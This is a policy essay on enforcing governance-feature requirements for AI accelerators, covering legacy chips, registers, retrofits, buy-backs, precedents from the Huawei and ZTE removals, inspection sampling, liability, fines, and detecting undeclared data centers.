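Suppose every new accelerator complies from the day a permit rule takes effect. If installed computing power grows by the same factor each year and nobody retires a legacy chip, the legacy share after *n* years is:

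legacy share = 1 ÷ (annual growth factor)ⁿ

The table uses 2.5-fold growth as an illustration and adds a slower case for comparison. The legacy amount is 1 throughout.

| Years after the rule | Total computing power at 2.5-fold growth | Legacy share at 2.5-fold growth | Legacy share at 1.5-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 2.5 | 40% | 67% |
| 2 | 6.25 | 16% | 44% |
| 3 | 15.6 | 6.4% | 30% |

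Fast growth quickly shrinks the legacy chips' share of the total, but those chips can still do as much computing as before. *The Closing Window* argues that a large enough number of untracked chips could undermine restrictions on AI even if most chips are easy to track. Half of one percent of today's 20.2 million frontier AI chips is 101,000, and some developers train a frontier model on about that many. The old chips will also become more useful as training methods improve. *The Closing Window* cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the lowest rate, three years from now a fixed stock of chips could do what would take 27 times as many chips with today's methods.

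If cheating left just 5% of new computing power without working features, the total without them would grow to 1.73 times the original legacy amount after three years. Its share of the world's computing power would still fall to 11%, so a regulator that watched only the share might think the problem was shrinking.

Because the stock of chips is growing fast, delaying the rules would also increase the legacy stock. If a government passed the law today but gave the industry two years to prepare, the legacy stock would be 6.25 times as large when the rules took effect as it is now. Buyers might also rush to get unmonitored chips before the deadline. *The Closing Window* warns that governments might stockpile chips if they expected a prohibition. A state could reduce this risk by treating only chips installed before the law was announced as legacy chips, and by starting with features that already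 exist, such as attestation.

### What could a state do with legacy chips?

A permit system would have to begin with registration. Operators might have six months to declare their legacy chips and receive a temporary permit for them. After that, running an undeclared chip would be an offence. Aarne and Petrie would set a fairly low threshold for registering data-center chips, because a registry costs little to run and would make it much easier to add oversight later if old chips turned out to be more dangerous than expected. A company with 50 H100s might only have to fill in a form each year.

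Chipmakers' sales records would reveal many owners who failed to register, but smuggled chips often have no formal records. Their owners would be unlikely to come forward if they expected prosecution. An amnesty might persuade some of them, though it would let people keep the proceeds of smuggling.

The state could then require operators to keep large groups of legacy chips at monitored sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that inspectors count the chips in a data center and install cameras to make sure none leave. This could begin immediately because it needs no new technology. Aarne and Petrie add that a trusted party should install tamper-resistant cameras, placed so the video does not reveal what the chips are computing.

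Restricting the network connections between chips can limit what they can do, even though cameras cannot show the regulator how an operator uses them. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and a very slow connection to everything else. Such a group could be used to answer text questions but could not efficiently join a large training run.

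A group of chips sends far less data when it generates text than when it trains a model with other groups. Suppose a group may send 10 megabytes per second. Generating 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per second, at 4 bytes each, would use 0.4 megabytes per second. In ordinary distributed training, groups must repeatedly exchange updates to the whole model. For a model with a trillion parameters at 2 bytes each, a single update would be 2 terabytes and take more than two days to send. Researchers are finding ways to send smaller updates less often, so the regulator would have to review the limit regularly. Scher and Thiergart think operators could probably impose the limit with minor modifications to existing technology. Operators would not have to show anyone their code, but the regulator would need physical access to the site.

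Monitoring only the largest sites might not be enough. Scher and Thiergart point out that operators could secretly combine several sites with around 5,000 chips each for a large training run.

Retrofitting would let an operator keep its chips and bring them into the normal system. A firmware update would be the quickest method, but a secure processor beside the chip would resist tampering better. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one FlexHEG-type version in under two years, then add it to existing chips. That is faster than Petrie and colleagues expect for a version with high physical security.

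Inspectors would have to install the device themselves or watch it being installed, because an operator could otherwise install it incorrectly on purpose. Today's 20.2 million chips would fill about 2.5 million eight-chip servers. If one team could retrofit 10 servers a day for 250 days a year, about 1,000 teams could finish in one year, or about 340 teams in three. That is a large program, but a group of wealthy countries could feasibly run it. Operators would lose little in comparison, about $480 in rent for each day an eight-chip server is offline, at $2.50 per chip-hour.

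A retrofit could not undo earlier tampering. Someone may already have extracted a chip's secret key while the owner had the chip. The added processor would have a new key, but inspectors would still have to attach the processor so that nobody could later connect it to a different chip.

Some owners would prefer to sell their chips, and the state could offer to buy them at a fixed price. The United States did something similar when it paid small telephone companies to replace Huawei equipment. A buy-back would be cheapest after most of the chips had lost their value. If a tenth of today's 20.2 million chips were still running by then, and each was worth an assumed $5,000, buying them all would cost about $10 billion. The state should pay only for chips on the register, or people would import old ones to sell to it. It would also need to destroy the chips it bought, because any it resold abroad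 would only move to a country with weaker rules. Aarne and Petrie recommend sending failed FlexHEG devices to a trusted facility for destruction, and the same procedure could work here.

Finally, the state could set a date after which nobody may run a legacy chip. There is a precedent in zoning law. When an American city bans a type of land use, existing businesses can usually continue, but some cities make them stop after a fixed number of years, so that they have time to recover their investment. Courts in many states have accepted these deadlines, though some states require compensation.

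Five years might be a reasonable period for chips. If total computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, the legacy chips would by then provide only about 1% of it, so the economy would lose little by switching them off. The security benefit would be much larger, because the state would remove all the original unmonitored stock. At 1.5-fold growth, the share would still be 13%, and operators would have a stronger case for more time.

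Data-center operators would probably ask for more time to comply. Lee (2026), in *Data centre operators seek adequate time to meet green targets*, reports that during a consultation in July, Singapore's operators asked for enough time to meet new energy-efficiency rules. Members of parliament later asked whether the government would help pay for upgrades to older sites. Chips are easier to replace than cooling systems because operators already replace chips every few years. But a small company that bought used H100s last month would lose more from a fixed deadline than a large company that was about to replace its H100s.

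### Should gaming cards be exempt?

A strict threshold could also cover the most powerful gaming cards. Nvidia's RTX 4090 has a TPP of about 5,300, or a third of an H100's, so roughly 2,300 of them would exceed the 12,000,000 limit in the American cloud rule. They would make a worse training cluster than H100s with the same total TPP, because they have less memory and slower connections to one another.

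Besides the small number of cards and the difficulty of hiding a stockpile, one reason Aarne and Petrie give for exempting them is that a state could not realistically recall the cards people already own. Restrictions on new cards would do little to stop criminals, who could use old ones, but would still cost money and inconvenience ordinary buyers. Aarne and Petrie also think it will probably never be feasible to train a very powerful model, by the standards of the time, across large numbers of home computers.

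One proposal accepts that malicious actors could use gaming cards to run or modify smaller models. To make large clusters of these cards less likely, it suggests asking distributors to prove that a random sample of cards went to ordinary consumers. A small tax on fast networking features could also encourage manufacturers to sell cards that work well for games but are harder to link together.

The exemption for gaming cards works only as long as a single consumer card cannot train a catastrophically dangerous model. *The Closing Window* notes that if one could, governing AI through computing power would probably become infeasible. Extending the rule to gaming cards would not help much then, because inspectors would have to check hundreds of millions of homes.

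A permit system could regulate chips by where they are used instead of by product type, so that a gaming card would count toward a data center's total TPP but be exempt in a home. Operators could not avoid the rule by filling a warehouse with gaming cards, and people who play games at home would not have to deal with the regulator.

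## What happened when governments barred particular equipment from use?

Several governments have told companies to stop using or buying equipment from particular makers. Their experience is evidence of how a ban on chips without governance features might work. Britain and the United States did this with telecoms equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. The United States and China have since applied similar rules to chips.

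### Britain's order to remove Huawei from 5G networks

In July 2020 the British government announced that mobile operators must stop buying Huawei equipment for their 5G networks by the end of that year, and remove all of it by the end of 2027. It had no power to enforce this until Parliament passed a telecoms security law in 2021. In October 2022 it sent legal directions to 35 operators. They contain 12 requirements, according to Ofcom's *Monitoring direction under s.105Z12 of the Communications Act 2003*. (Ofcom is the telecoms regulator.)

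The UK government's *Final Huawei Designated Vendor Direction* bars operators from using Huawei equipment procured after December 31, 2020, in their 5G networks. An operator that bought such equipment in 2021 therefore had to stop using it in 2022, even though the direction did not exist at the time of purchase. A state could backdate its limit for legacy chips in the same way, but UK operators still had more than five months to stock up between the announcement and the cut-off.

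The UK government had wanted Huawei out of the network core, the central systems that route traffic, by January 2023, and limited to 35% of full-fibre broadband access networks by July 2023. Comms Business' *Huawei kit removal legal documents handed to operators* reports that the first deadline moved to the end of December 2023 and the second to October. The UK government's *Huawei legal notices issued* explains that the original dates could have led to outages at a few operators, because the pandemic and supply problems had delayed their work. BT, one of the largest operators, still missed the extended deadline for its core.

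The minister responsible told Parliament in 2020 that the restrictions on Huawei would cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by two to three years. BT estimated its own costs at about £500 million. The government offered no compensation, so the operators had to pay.

Operators that disobey face fines of up to 10% of turnover or £100,000 a day, according to ISPreview's *Gov Hands Huawei Legal Notices to UK Mobile and Broadband ISPs* (2022). The daily fine is weak, because it would take almost 14 years to reach BT's £500 million. BT's revenue is about £20 billion a year, so a 10% fine could reach £2 billion if all of it counted. But Parallel Parliament's *Electronic Communications (Networks and Services) (Designated Vendor Directions) (Penalties) Order 2025* (2025) records a minister still presenting the rules for calculating turnover in March 2025, 29 months after the operators received their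 directions. The government does not appear to have fined anyone.

The public cannot tell how well the operators have complied. In March 2026 someone asked Ofcom for a list of breaches by the four big mobile companies. Ofcom replied that it held no such list, although it collects information on operators' progress and reports to the government (*Freedom of Information request*, 2026). It suggested asking the ministry, and warned that national-security exceptions might apply to future requests. Britain's experience so far shows that operators will accept a long deadline backed by a large fine, but not whether they will meet it.

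### The US program that pays carriers to remove Huawei and ZTE

Under a US law of March 2020, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecoms, reimburses smaller carriers for removing, replacing and destroying Huawei and ZTE equipment. Carriers must remove the equipment if they join the program or receive certain federal subsidies, but other private companies can keep what they have.

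The first problem was a shortage of money. In 2020 the FCC used carriers' own reports to estimate that the work would cost about $1.8 billion, and Congress provided $1.9 billion. When the carriers applied, their reasonable costs came to $4.98 billion, according to the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026). So in 2022 the FCC could give recipients only 39.5% of their approved amounts. Congress did not close the gap until December 2024, when it let the agency borrow the remaining $3.08 billion. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury* reports that the FCC has repaid the loan with proceeds from a June 2026 auction of radio spectrum.

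The approved cost was about 2.7 times the first estimate. A state planning to buy back legacy AI chips might also underestimate the cost, since it too would depend on owners to report what they had. If the cost of the $10 billion buy-back described earlier grew by the same factor, it would reach $27 billion.

Once they had full funding, most carriers had until May 8, 2026, to finish. By mid-June they had certified that the work was complete for 53 of 126 projects, or 42%, more than six years after the law passed. The FCC based its account of the delays on the 80 status updates it had most recently received:

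| Problem | Share of carriers reporting it | Share six months earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Getting replacement equipment | 35% | 17% |
| Shortage of workers | 15% | 9% |
| Weather | 15% | 4% |
| Permits and access to sites | 11% | Not given |

More money did not solve these problems, and most of them became more common as the deadline approached. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Grants 26 Rip and Replace Extensions* reports that the FCC gave carriers up to six more months and did not plan further extensions, but the agency granted four more in September. The FCC's *Streamlined Resolution of Requests* (2026) gives the reasons. Country Wireless, in northern Wisconsin, had five towers left, but the towers' owner allowed only certified crews to work on them and the crew it had booked withdrew. NfinityLink was given until March 2027 after a ransomware attack and a delivery of faulty power equipment. It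 also faced a wait of up to 12 months for core network parts because data-center construction had used up the supply.

A deadline for replacing legacy AI chips could cause a worse shortage, because every operator would order from the same few chipmakers at once. Retrofitting would help, since an operator that can update a chip does not have to wait for a new one.

Some carriers also lost track of what they removed. Texas 10, a broadband company that is closing down, certified that it had disposed of all its Huawei and ZTE equipment, but it had lost some of it. The FCC's *Texas 10, LLC* (2026) settled the case for $10,000, noting that the company had not claimed money for the lost items and was forthcoming when asked. Law360's *Utah Broadband Settles FCC Probe Over Lost Huawei Gear* describes a similar settlement for $11,000, and Pillsbury's *FCC Enforcement Monitor July 2026* (2026) reports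 one with a Louisiana provider for $10,000. The three payments total about a tenth of the assumed price of one eight-chip AI server.

Lost equipment would be a bigger problem under a chip rule than with Huawei equipment, because a lost accelerator can be used in another data center, while an old Huawei radio in a warehouse is of little use to anyone. A regulator would therefore want proof that a legacy chip had been destroyed before removing it from the register.

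The reimbursement program does not prevent new purchases, which the FCC limits by refusing to authorize equipment on a list of security risks. In 2022 it stopped approving new Huawei and ZTE models, but models it had already approved stayed on sale. Deng (2026) reports in *US agency to extend ban on Chinese telecoms tech* that the agency moved in June 2026 to ban imports of these models too. According to Law360's *FCC Wants To Extend Covered List's Reach To Components*, the FCC also plans to cover the parts inside finished products. If a chip rule applied only to models released after it took effect, makers could likewise keep producing older models without the governance features.

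### The ban on federal purchases of certain Chinese chips

Section 5949 of the US defence act for fiscal year 2023 bars federal agencies, from December 23, 2027, from buying electronics that contain chips from SMIC, which makes processors for other companies, or from the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. The ban also covers some equipment that merely works with such electronics, if the government would use it in a critical system. Congress allowed five years before the ban starts, and officials took more than three of them to propose detailed rules. Inside Government Contracts' *FAR Council Issues Notice of Proposed Rulemaking to Implement Prohibition on Acquisition* (2026) dates the proposal to February 17, 2026. The rules do not appear to be final yet, so nobody can measure compliance.

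The FAR Council, the group of agencies that writes federal purchasing rules, describes the proposed ban and its expected cost in *Federal Acquisition Regulation Prohibition on Certain Semiconductor Products and Services* (2026). Agencies could keep equipment they already had and continue buying spare parts for it, even if the parts contained banned chips. Products with no alternative would get an extra year, and agency heads could grant renewable waivers of up to two years each.

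The rule would cost $1.859 billion over ten years, and companies would pay almost all of it. In the first year they would spend about $194 million learning what the rule requires. About 45,900 contractors and 229,500 of their suppliers would have to find out where the chips in their products come from. The Council estimates that 5% of these companies would find a banned chip, but its figure of 2,295 is 5% of the contractors alone. Including the suppliers would raise it to nearly 13,800, so the Council may have underestimated the cost of finding and replacing the chips.

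These chips are hard to check for because they can be small parts deep inside a product. A company that sells the government a server may know who made its main processor but not who made a memory chip on a board from a supplier's supplier. The Council considered requiring a full list of parts but decided this would cost too much for now. Instead, a company would make a "reasonable inquiry", which could include searching suppliers' websites, and certify the result.

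The proposal also encourages companies to admit mistakes. A contractor that discovers a banned chip must report it within 72 hours, and faces no civil liability if another company made the product. A data-center regulator could offer similar protection to an operator that promptly reported a chip with a disabled feature. Without that protection, an operator might remove the chip and not report it.

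Governments can also change their minds about which makers to exclude. In February 2026 the Pentagon published a new version of a separate list of Chinese companies that left out CXMT and YMTC, then withdrew it within hours. DLA Piper (2026) reports that the Pentagon gave no public explanation. Only Congress could remove the two companies from the Section 5949 ban, because the statute names them, but a supplier planning several years ahead could reasonably wonder whether they were becoming more or less acceptable.

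### The American warning about Huawei's AI chips

In May 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) warned companies everywhere against using Huawei's Ascend chips, the best-known Chinese accelerators. The warning is the closest thing to a worldwide ban on using a particular AI chip.

American export law can apply to a chip that never enters the United States, because Chinese designers and factories rely on American software and equipment. According to BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025), it is highly probable that making these chips required an American licence. If the maker had no licence, the chip probably comes from a violation, and General Prohibition 10 forbids anyone who knows of a violation from buying, selling, servicing or using the item involved. By publishing the warning, BIS made it much harder for a company to claim that it did not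 know.

The guidance names the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D and says that other advanced Chinese chips may be covered too. It took effect at once, and violators could face fines, prison and the loss of access to American exports. A company may still obtain one of these chips solely to test what it can do.

Lawyers describe the force of the BIS guidance on Chinese AI chips in different ways. Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* concludes that it "amounts to prohibitions" on Americans and foreigners alike. Lichtenbaum (2025), in *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use*, presents it as notice that the chips were likely made illegally. BIS's first press release described using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" as a violation. BIS soon replaced this with a milder warning about risks, although the guidance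 still addresses companies "in the United States and abroad".

BIS published no estimate of what the warning would cost, and does not appear to have punished anyone for using an Ascend chip. The warning may have had some effect outside China. Within a week, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a plan to install 3,000 Ascend chips, and her office withdrew the statement a day later without explanation. The warning did not stop companies in China from using the chips. China's commerce ministry responded that anyone who helped carry out the American measures might be breaking Chinese law. A company with business in both countries could therefore be punished by the United States for using the chips and by China for refusing to use them.

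A state would have similar trouble banning the use abroad of chips without governance features. The United States can threaten foreign operators because many of them need American technology, but even it has little influence over companies whose own government wants them to do the opposite.

### China's restrictions on foreign chips

Six months after the American warning, China told new data center projects that had received any state money to use only domestic AI chips. This comes from *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025), a Reuters report in Free Malaysia Today based on two unnamed sources. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips they had installed or cancel plans to buy them. Officials would decide case by case about projects further along. PC Gamer's *Raising a digital digit to Nvidia* mentions an earlier instruction, from August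 2025, that data centers should get at least half their chips from Chinese makers.

The number of operators affected is unknown. State funding for AI data centers had exceeded $100 billion since 2021, and most Chinese data centers had received some, but Reuters' sources did not know whether the guidance applied nationwide. China did not publish the guidance or any penalties. At least one project, in the northwest, stopped before construction began.

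The 30% threshold is a simple way to decide who has spent too much to start again. It would work less well in a law with a long notice period, because developers could hurry to pass 30% before the law took effect. China avoided this by giving almost no notice, which hurt companies that had bought foreign chips in good faith.

The restriction could also help the United States in one way. TechInformed points out that it would curb the use of advanced Nvidia chips that reach China through unofficial channels. If officials enforce it, smugglers will lose some potential customers.

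The harm to China depends on how quickly its own chipmakers can expand. Reuters noted in 2025 that American sanctions were limiting production at SMIC and that the new guidance could leave China further behind in computing power. Chips remain scarce a year later. Kok, Yew and Ng (2026) report in *Jensen Huang is back* that Tencent and Alibaba have warned of delays and possible cuts to their expansion plans. They attribute the worsening shortage to the new American rules, which shows that giving up foreign chips is harder when domestic ones are already scarce.

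Nvidia said in 2025 that its share of China's AI chip market had fallen from 95% in 2022 to zero. The drop does not measure compliance with the guidance, because American export controls had already kept Nvidia's best chips out and Chinese officials had been discouraging purchases of the others.

China has also used a standard that does not mention nationality. In March 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that China's economic planning agency was advising companies to use chips that met strict energy-efficiency limits when they built or expanded data centers. Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed to satisfy American export rules, did not meet the efficiency limits. Officials had not enforced the limits strictly, and large Chinese companies had kept buying the H20.

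These limits are the closest example here to a rule about governance features, because they concern what a chip can do and any maker could in principle meet them. But energy efficiency depends mostly on a chip's design, so a laboratory can test a few H20s and apply the result to all of them. A governance feature, however, can be switched on in one chip and off in another of the same model.

### When a required feature becomes a reason for exclusion

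In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected security risks in its H20 AI chip. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking in exported chips, and American experts' claims that Nvidia had mature technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips contained any backdoor. The regulator does not appear to have published a finding, but Chinese officials later discouraged companies from buying the H20.

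This is the opposite of a rule that requires governance features, so the same function could make a chip legal in one country and unacceptable in another. Governments can object before such a rule becomes law. The Chip Security Act was only a bill when the regulator questioned Nvidia. Suspicion would be easier to justify now that Nvidia plans to require foreign neoclouds to run Fleet Intelligence, which sends data about their chips to Nvidia's cloud.

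China probably had motives besides security. It wants its own chipmakers to grow, and its guidance for state-funded data centers excludes foreign chips whatever features they have. Nvidia might therefore gain little in China by promising to leave tracking out. The conflict could matter more in countries with no large chipmakers to protect, where a government might accept monitoring by its own regulator but not by the US government or an American company.

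A chipmaker could respond by selling versions with and without the features. This would satisfy both kinds of country, but it would also maintain a supply of new chips without the features that smugglers could take into participating states. The chipmaker could avoid making a second chip by selling the same hardware with the features switched off, but a suspicious buyer would have to trust that they were really off. An attestation would not reassure a buyer who distrusted the company that certified the firmware. Proving that a chip with tens of billions of transistors has no hidden function is also much harder than showing that a declared function works.

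Letting each country's regulator hold the keys and run the checks on its own territory seems more promising. A Brazilian regulator could then verify chips in Brazil without sending their locations abroad. But other participating states would have to trust its reports, and the arrangement would do less to expose smuggling if Brazil's government tolerated it.

### How much carries over to a rule on features?

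Most of these governments had to determine who made a piece of equipment, whereas a regulator enforcing a rule on governance features would have to check what each chip can currently do.

| Rule | What makes equipment unacceptable | How someone could check |
|---|---|---|
| British and US removals | Huawei or, in the US, ZTE made it | Read the label or invoice |
| Section 5949 | It contains a chip from a named maker | Ask every supplier, or take it apart |
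| Ascend guidance | It is an advanced Chinese chip, probably made without a US licence | Identify the model, then ask the supplier about licences |
| China's state-funded data centers | A foreign company made the chip | Read the label or invoice |
| China's efficiency limits | The model uses too much energy | Test a few samples of the model |
| A governance-feature rule | The chip lacks a required feature, or the feature is off | Test every chip repeatedly |

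It is usually easy to see who made a piece of equipment, and an operator cannot change that. Even so, Britain gave operators more than seven years to remove one company's products, and some American carriers misreported what had happened to their barred equipment. A rule requiring governance features would face the same shortages and record-keeping errors, and the regulator would also have to run a technical test that operators might try to defeat. Daily tests at a site with 8,000 accelerators would produce 2.9 million results a year.

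The chips could automate most of that work. An accelerator with working attestation and location checks can send reports every day, and the regulator can investigate when they stop, whereas a Huawei radio has no way to alert the FCC when someone moves it to another building. To find unregistered chips, the regulator would still need inspectors to enter buildings and count the chips inside, and the FCC has had trouble even getting in. In May 2026 it proposed a $14,000 fine against Stealth Communications, a carrier in the removal program, for refusing to let inspectors into two of its premises.

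## How would inspectors enforce the rule on operators?

A chip rule would need to give inspectors a clear right of entry and make refusal expensive, because a large AI company would not let them in just to avoid a $14,000 fine. American inspectors generally need a warrant if a business turns them away, but a judge can issue one for a routine inspection without evidence of wrongdoing if the regulator chose the site under a neutral plan. Random selection should qualify, though the regulator would first need a list of sites to choose from.

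### Registering sites and chips

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would give each government 120 days to register its larger groups of AI chips, including their location, type, quantity, serial numbers and connections to one another. The government would have to update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A national regulator could impose the same duties on operators.

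The regulator would also want to know the layout of each building. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests checking a data center's design and visiting it during construction to make sure it has no hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do. This would be harder at a site already full of equipment.

After the first declaration, the register would work like a bank account:

expected chips = chips at the last count + arrivals − departures

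Suppose an operator had 10,000 chips at the last count and has since received 1,200, sent 300 away for repair and had 150 destroyed. Inspectors should find 10,750. If they find 10,650, the operator has to explain what happened to the missing 100.

An operator could easily excuse missing chips by claiming that they broke and were thrown away. Scher and colleagues would therefore count a broken chip as working until officials certify its destruction, and would forbid anyone from salvaging or reselling its parts without permission.

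An operator can still file a false declaration. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists on the UN Scientific Advisory Board, notes that self-reporting by AI developers does not replace outside checks.

### When a chip stops reporting

The regulator's software would compare each chip's regular attestations with the register. Most missing attestations would have innocent causes, so the regulator would need a way to decide which to investigate. For example, if all eight chips in a server stop reporting at the same time, the server has probably failed, but an inspector should visit if 200 chips in different servers stop reporting soon after a new customer arrives.

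Inspectors would need another way to check older chips that cannot attest. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes power meters and network monitors that operators could add to existing hardware. These devices would detect tampering and send signed records of how much energy a chip used and how much it communicated. The records could help confirm that the chip was still in place and within the limit on its network connection, but they could not show what it was computing.

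### How many chips would inspectors need to check?

Inspectors would need to take two random samples at each site. They would pick serial numbers from the register and try to locate those chips, which would reveal any that were missing. They would also pick positions in the server racks and check the chips there against the register to find undeclared ones.

If a share *p* of the chips at a site lack the required feature and inspectors check *n* at random, the probability of finding at least one is:

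probability = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 1% of the chips lack the feature, each check has a 99% chance of missing the problem. The chance that 300 checks all miss it is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so 300 checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one bad chip. If only 0.2% of the chips lack the feature, inspectors need about 1,500 checks for the same confidence. The number of checks needed for 95% confidence is roughly 3 divided by the share of bad chips that inspectors want to detect.

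The number of checks needed to detect a 1% violation depends little on the size of the site. Inspectors would need 293 checks at a site with 8,000 chips and 299 at a much larger one. Sampling can therefore detect widespread cheating at a large data center with few checks, but it is a poor way to find a small group of chips. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of 16 bad chips among 100,000, inspectors would have to check about 17,000.

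The formula also assumes that inspectors choose each chip independently, so they should check one chip in each of 300 servers. Opening 38 eight-chip servers and checking all 304 chips inside would be quicker, but an operator who removes a feature will probably do so on whole servers. If 1% of servers lack the feature, a sample of 38 has only a 32% chance of including one of them.

Ordinary faults would make the results harder to interpret. If 0.1% of chips have a fault on any given day, a sample of 300 has a 26% chance of including at least one faulty chip, and a sample of 1,500 has a 78% chance. One failure would not prove cheating, so inspectors should ask whether the operator had already reported the fault, and look more closely if it had not.

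Several small inspections can replace a large one if the violation lasts. If 1% of a data center's chips are noncompliant, inspectors who check 100 chips at random have a 63% chance of finding at least one of them. If they repeat the inspection every three months and the operator changes nothing, that chance rises to 98% within a year. The visits should be unannounced so that the operator cannot fix the problem just beforehand.

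These calculations apply only to places where inspectors might take a sample. Suppose a company declares ten fully compliant data centers and keeps an eleventh secret. Inspectors could check every chip at the ten declared sites without learning anything about the eleventh.

### Comparing the register with other records

Sales records are the best place for inspectors to start. If a manufacturer sold an operator 12,000 chips and the operator has declared 10,000, the regulator can ask about the difference. Scher and colleagues would collect several years of records from chipmakers, distributors and the companies that build servers. They expect that even secret government projects got their chips through traceable channels at some point. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* adds that data centers contain many other specialized components, and the suppliers of those components may also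 know about undeclared sites.

Electricity records can reveal extra chips at a known site. Suppose a data center declares 8,000 H100s, which need about 10 megawatts, plus 2 megawatts for cooling. If it steadily draws 14 megawatts, the extra 2 could run about 1,300 more H100s and their cooling. At larger sites, the same percentage error in estimating demand leaves room for more undeclared chips. If the regulator can estimate a 100-megawatt site's expected demand only to within 5%, the operator could run about 3,300 undeclared H100s within the margin of error.

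Inspectors can learn less from network records about what the chips are doing. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that the most distinctive traffic in a training run stays inside the data center, where the chips exchange updates to the model. A site's outside connections carry only modest, irregular traffic, such as downloads of training data. But contracts for very fast connections between buildings could help a regulator decide whether to count the buildings as one site.

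### Who would be liable?

Suppose a property company owns a data center, a finance company owns the chips inside, a cloud provider leases and runs them, and an AI developer rents them from the cloud provider. If a chip's location check stops working, each of the four could blame another. A law could prevent this by making each company responsible for what it controls.

| Company | Main duty | When it would be liable |
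|---|---|---|
| Landlord | Identify the companies that keep chips in the building and admit inspectors | It supplies power to an unregistered operator or refuses entry |
| Chip owner | Register the chips and report sales, leases and losses | A chip is unregistered or missing |
| Cloud provider | Keep the features working | A chip runs without a feature for longer than the grace period |
| Tenant | Leave the features alone | It disables a feature or helps someone else do so |

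The cloud provider should be liable for a violation even if it did not know about it, since it can check its chips every day and the regulator cannot easily prove what its staff knew. If a tenant switched off a chip's governance feature, the provider could try to recover the fine under their contract. Prison sentences should require proof that someone broke the rule deliberately.

The American rule on remote access is more lenient because it applies only when a company has "knowledge" of how a data center will use the chips, according to Morrison Foerster. If a rule requiring governance features used a similar test, providers could benefit from not checking.

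The law would also need a default for who is liable when nobody has registered a chip. Making the owner liable would be simplest, because sales records usually identify the owner. The owner might be a shell company with no money, so the regulator should be able to collect the fine from its parent company.

### How large would the penalties have to be?

A fine deters a company that cares only about profit if its amount, multiplied by the chance of being caught, exceeds what the company gains by cheating. Suppose a provider disables the governance features on 1,000 of its 100,000 chips and rents them to customers who pay an extra $1 an hour per chip for secrecy. It would gain up to $8.8 million a year. If the regulator inspects a quarter of all sites each year and has a 95% chance of detecting the violation when it inspects the right site, the provider has about a 24% chance of being caught,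 so the fine would have to be at least $37 million.

A fixed maximum fine would probably be too low for some companies and needlessly high for others. The regulator could set the fine per chip per day. In this example, $37 million works out at about $100 per chip per day, and the total would rise if the provider cheated with more chips or for longer. Automatic reports would also make cheating more likely to be detected, so a smaller fine would be enough to deter it.

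The fine for refusing to admit inspectors should be at least as large as the fine for the worst violation they might have found. Otherwise, a company with something to hide would refuse and pay the smaller fine. For serious or repeated violations, the regulator could also seize the chips or withdraw the operator's permit.

Fines might not deter operators who aren't motivated by profit, such as a government agency or a group trying to build a dangerous model in secret. For these operators, the regulator would have to rely on finding the chips and taking control of them.

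### Finding sites that nobody declared

Koopmanschap and Barten give the most detailed public analysis of how small a data center can be before outsiders can no longer find it. They divide enforcement into three tasks: keeping monitored chips within the rules, stopping new chips from going elsewhere, and finding hidden chips. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as dangerous clusters get smaller.

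Inspectors would start with the 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI traced to an owning company. Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal which building it is in, but the regulator can ask the owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could also trace many of the remaining 4.5 million, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. The largest hidden cluster could therefore have at most about a million chips, but the missing chips could also be spread across 100 sites with 10,000 each, or many thousands of smaller sites.

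Satellites are the main tool for finding a data center without its owner's help. They can detect most sites with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents, which use about 10 megawatts, mainly by their cooling equipment. A site of that size fits into about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so one on such a small building stands out. Smaller data centers can use more ordinary cooling equipment, which makes them harder to detect.

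| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Cooling equipment outside | Where else it is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Much larger buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Packaged air conditioning | 43% of US commercial buildings |

The figure of 10,000 depends on a single 2025 study, in which the researcher Joshua Clymer tested a program for recognizing data centers. The program found every site in the sample above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones, which used 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. Four sites are too few to measure a detection rate, because a program that found half of all small data centers would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so detection might start to fail anywhere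 in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that more effort, or the methods of intelligence agencies, might find smaller sites.

The estimate also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the data center. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten do not think a search could rule out sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although a site at the top of that range would be hard to hide. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* mentions underwater data centers as one type that inspectors would struggle to find.

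Inspectors could also use electricity records to look for data centers, but many other businesses use power steadily all day. Paper mills and metal smelters do, as do cryptocurrency mines. Officials have identified 137 of these mines in the United States, some of which draw up to 500 megawatts. At 1 megawatt, a site could also be a hospital or a cold-storage warehouse. A utility can give inspectors a list of places to visit, but it cannot tell them which ones contain AI chips. Sensors that pick up vibrations from cooling equipment could help confirm a suspicion, though someone would have to place them near the building.

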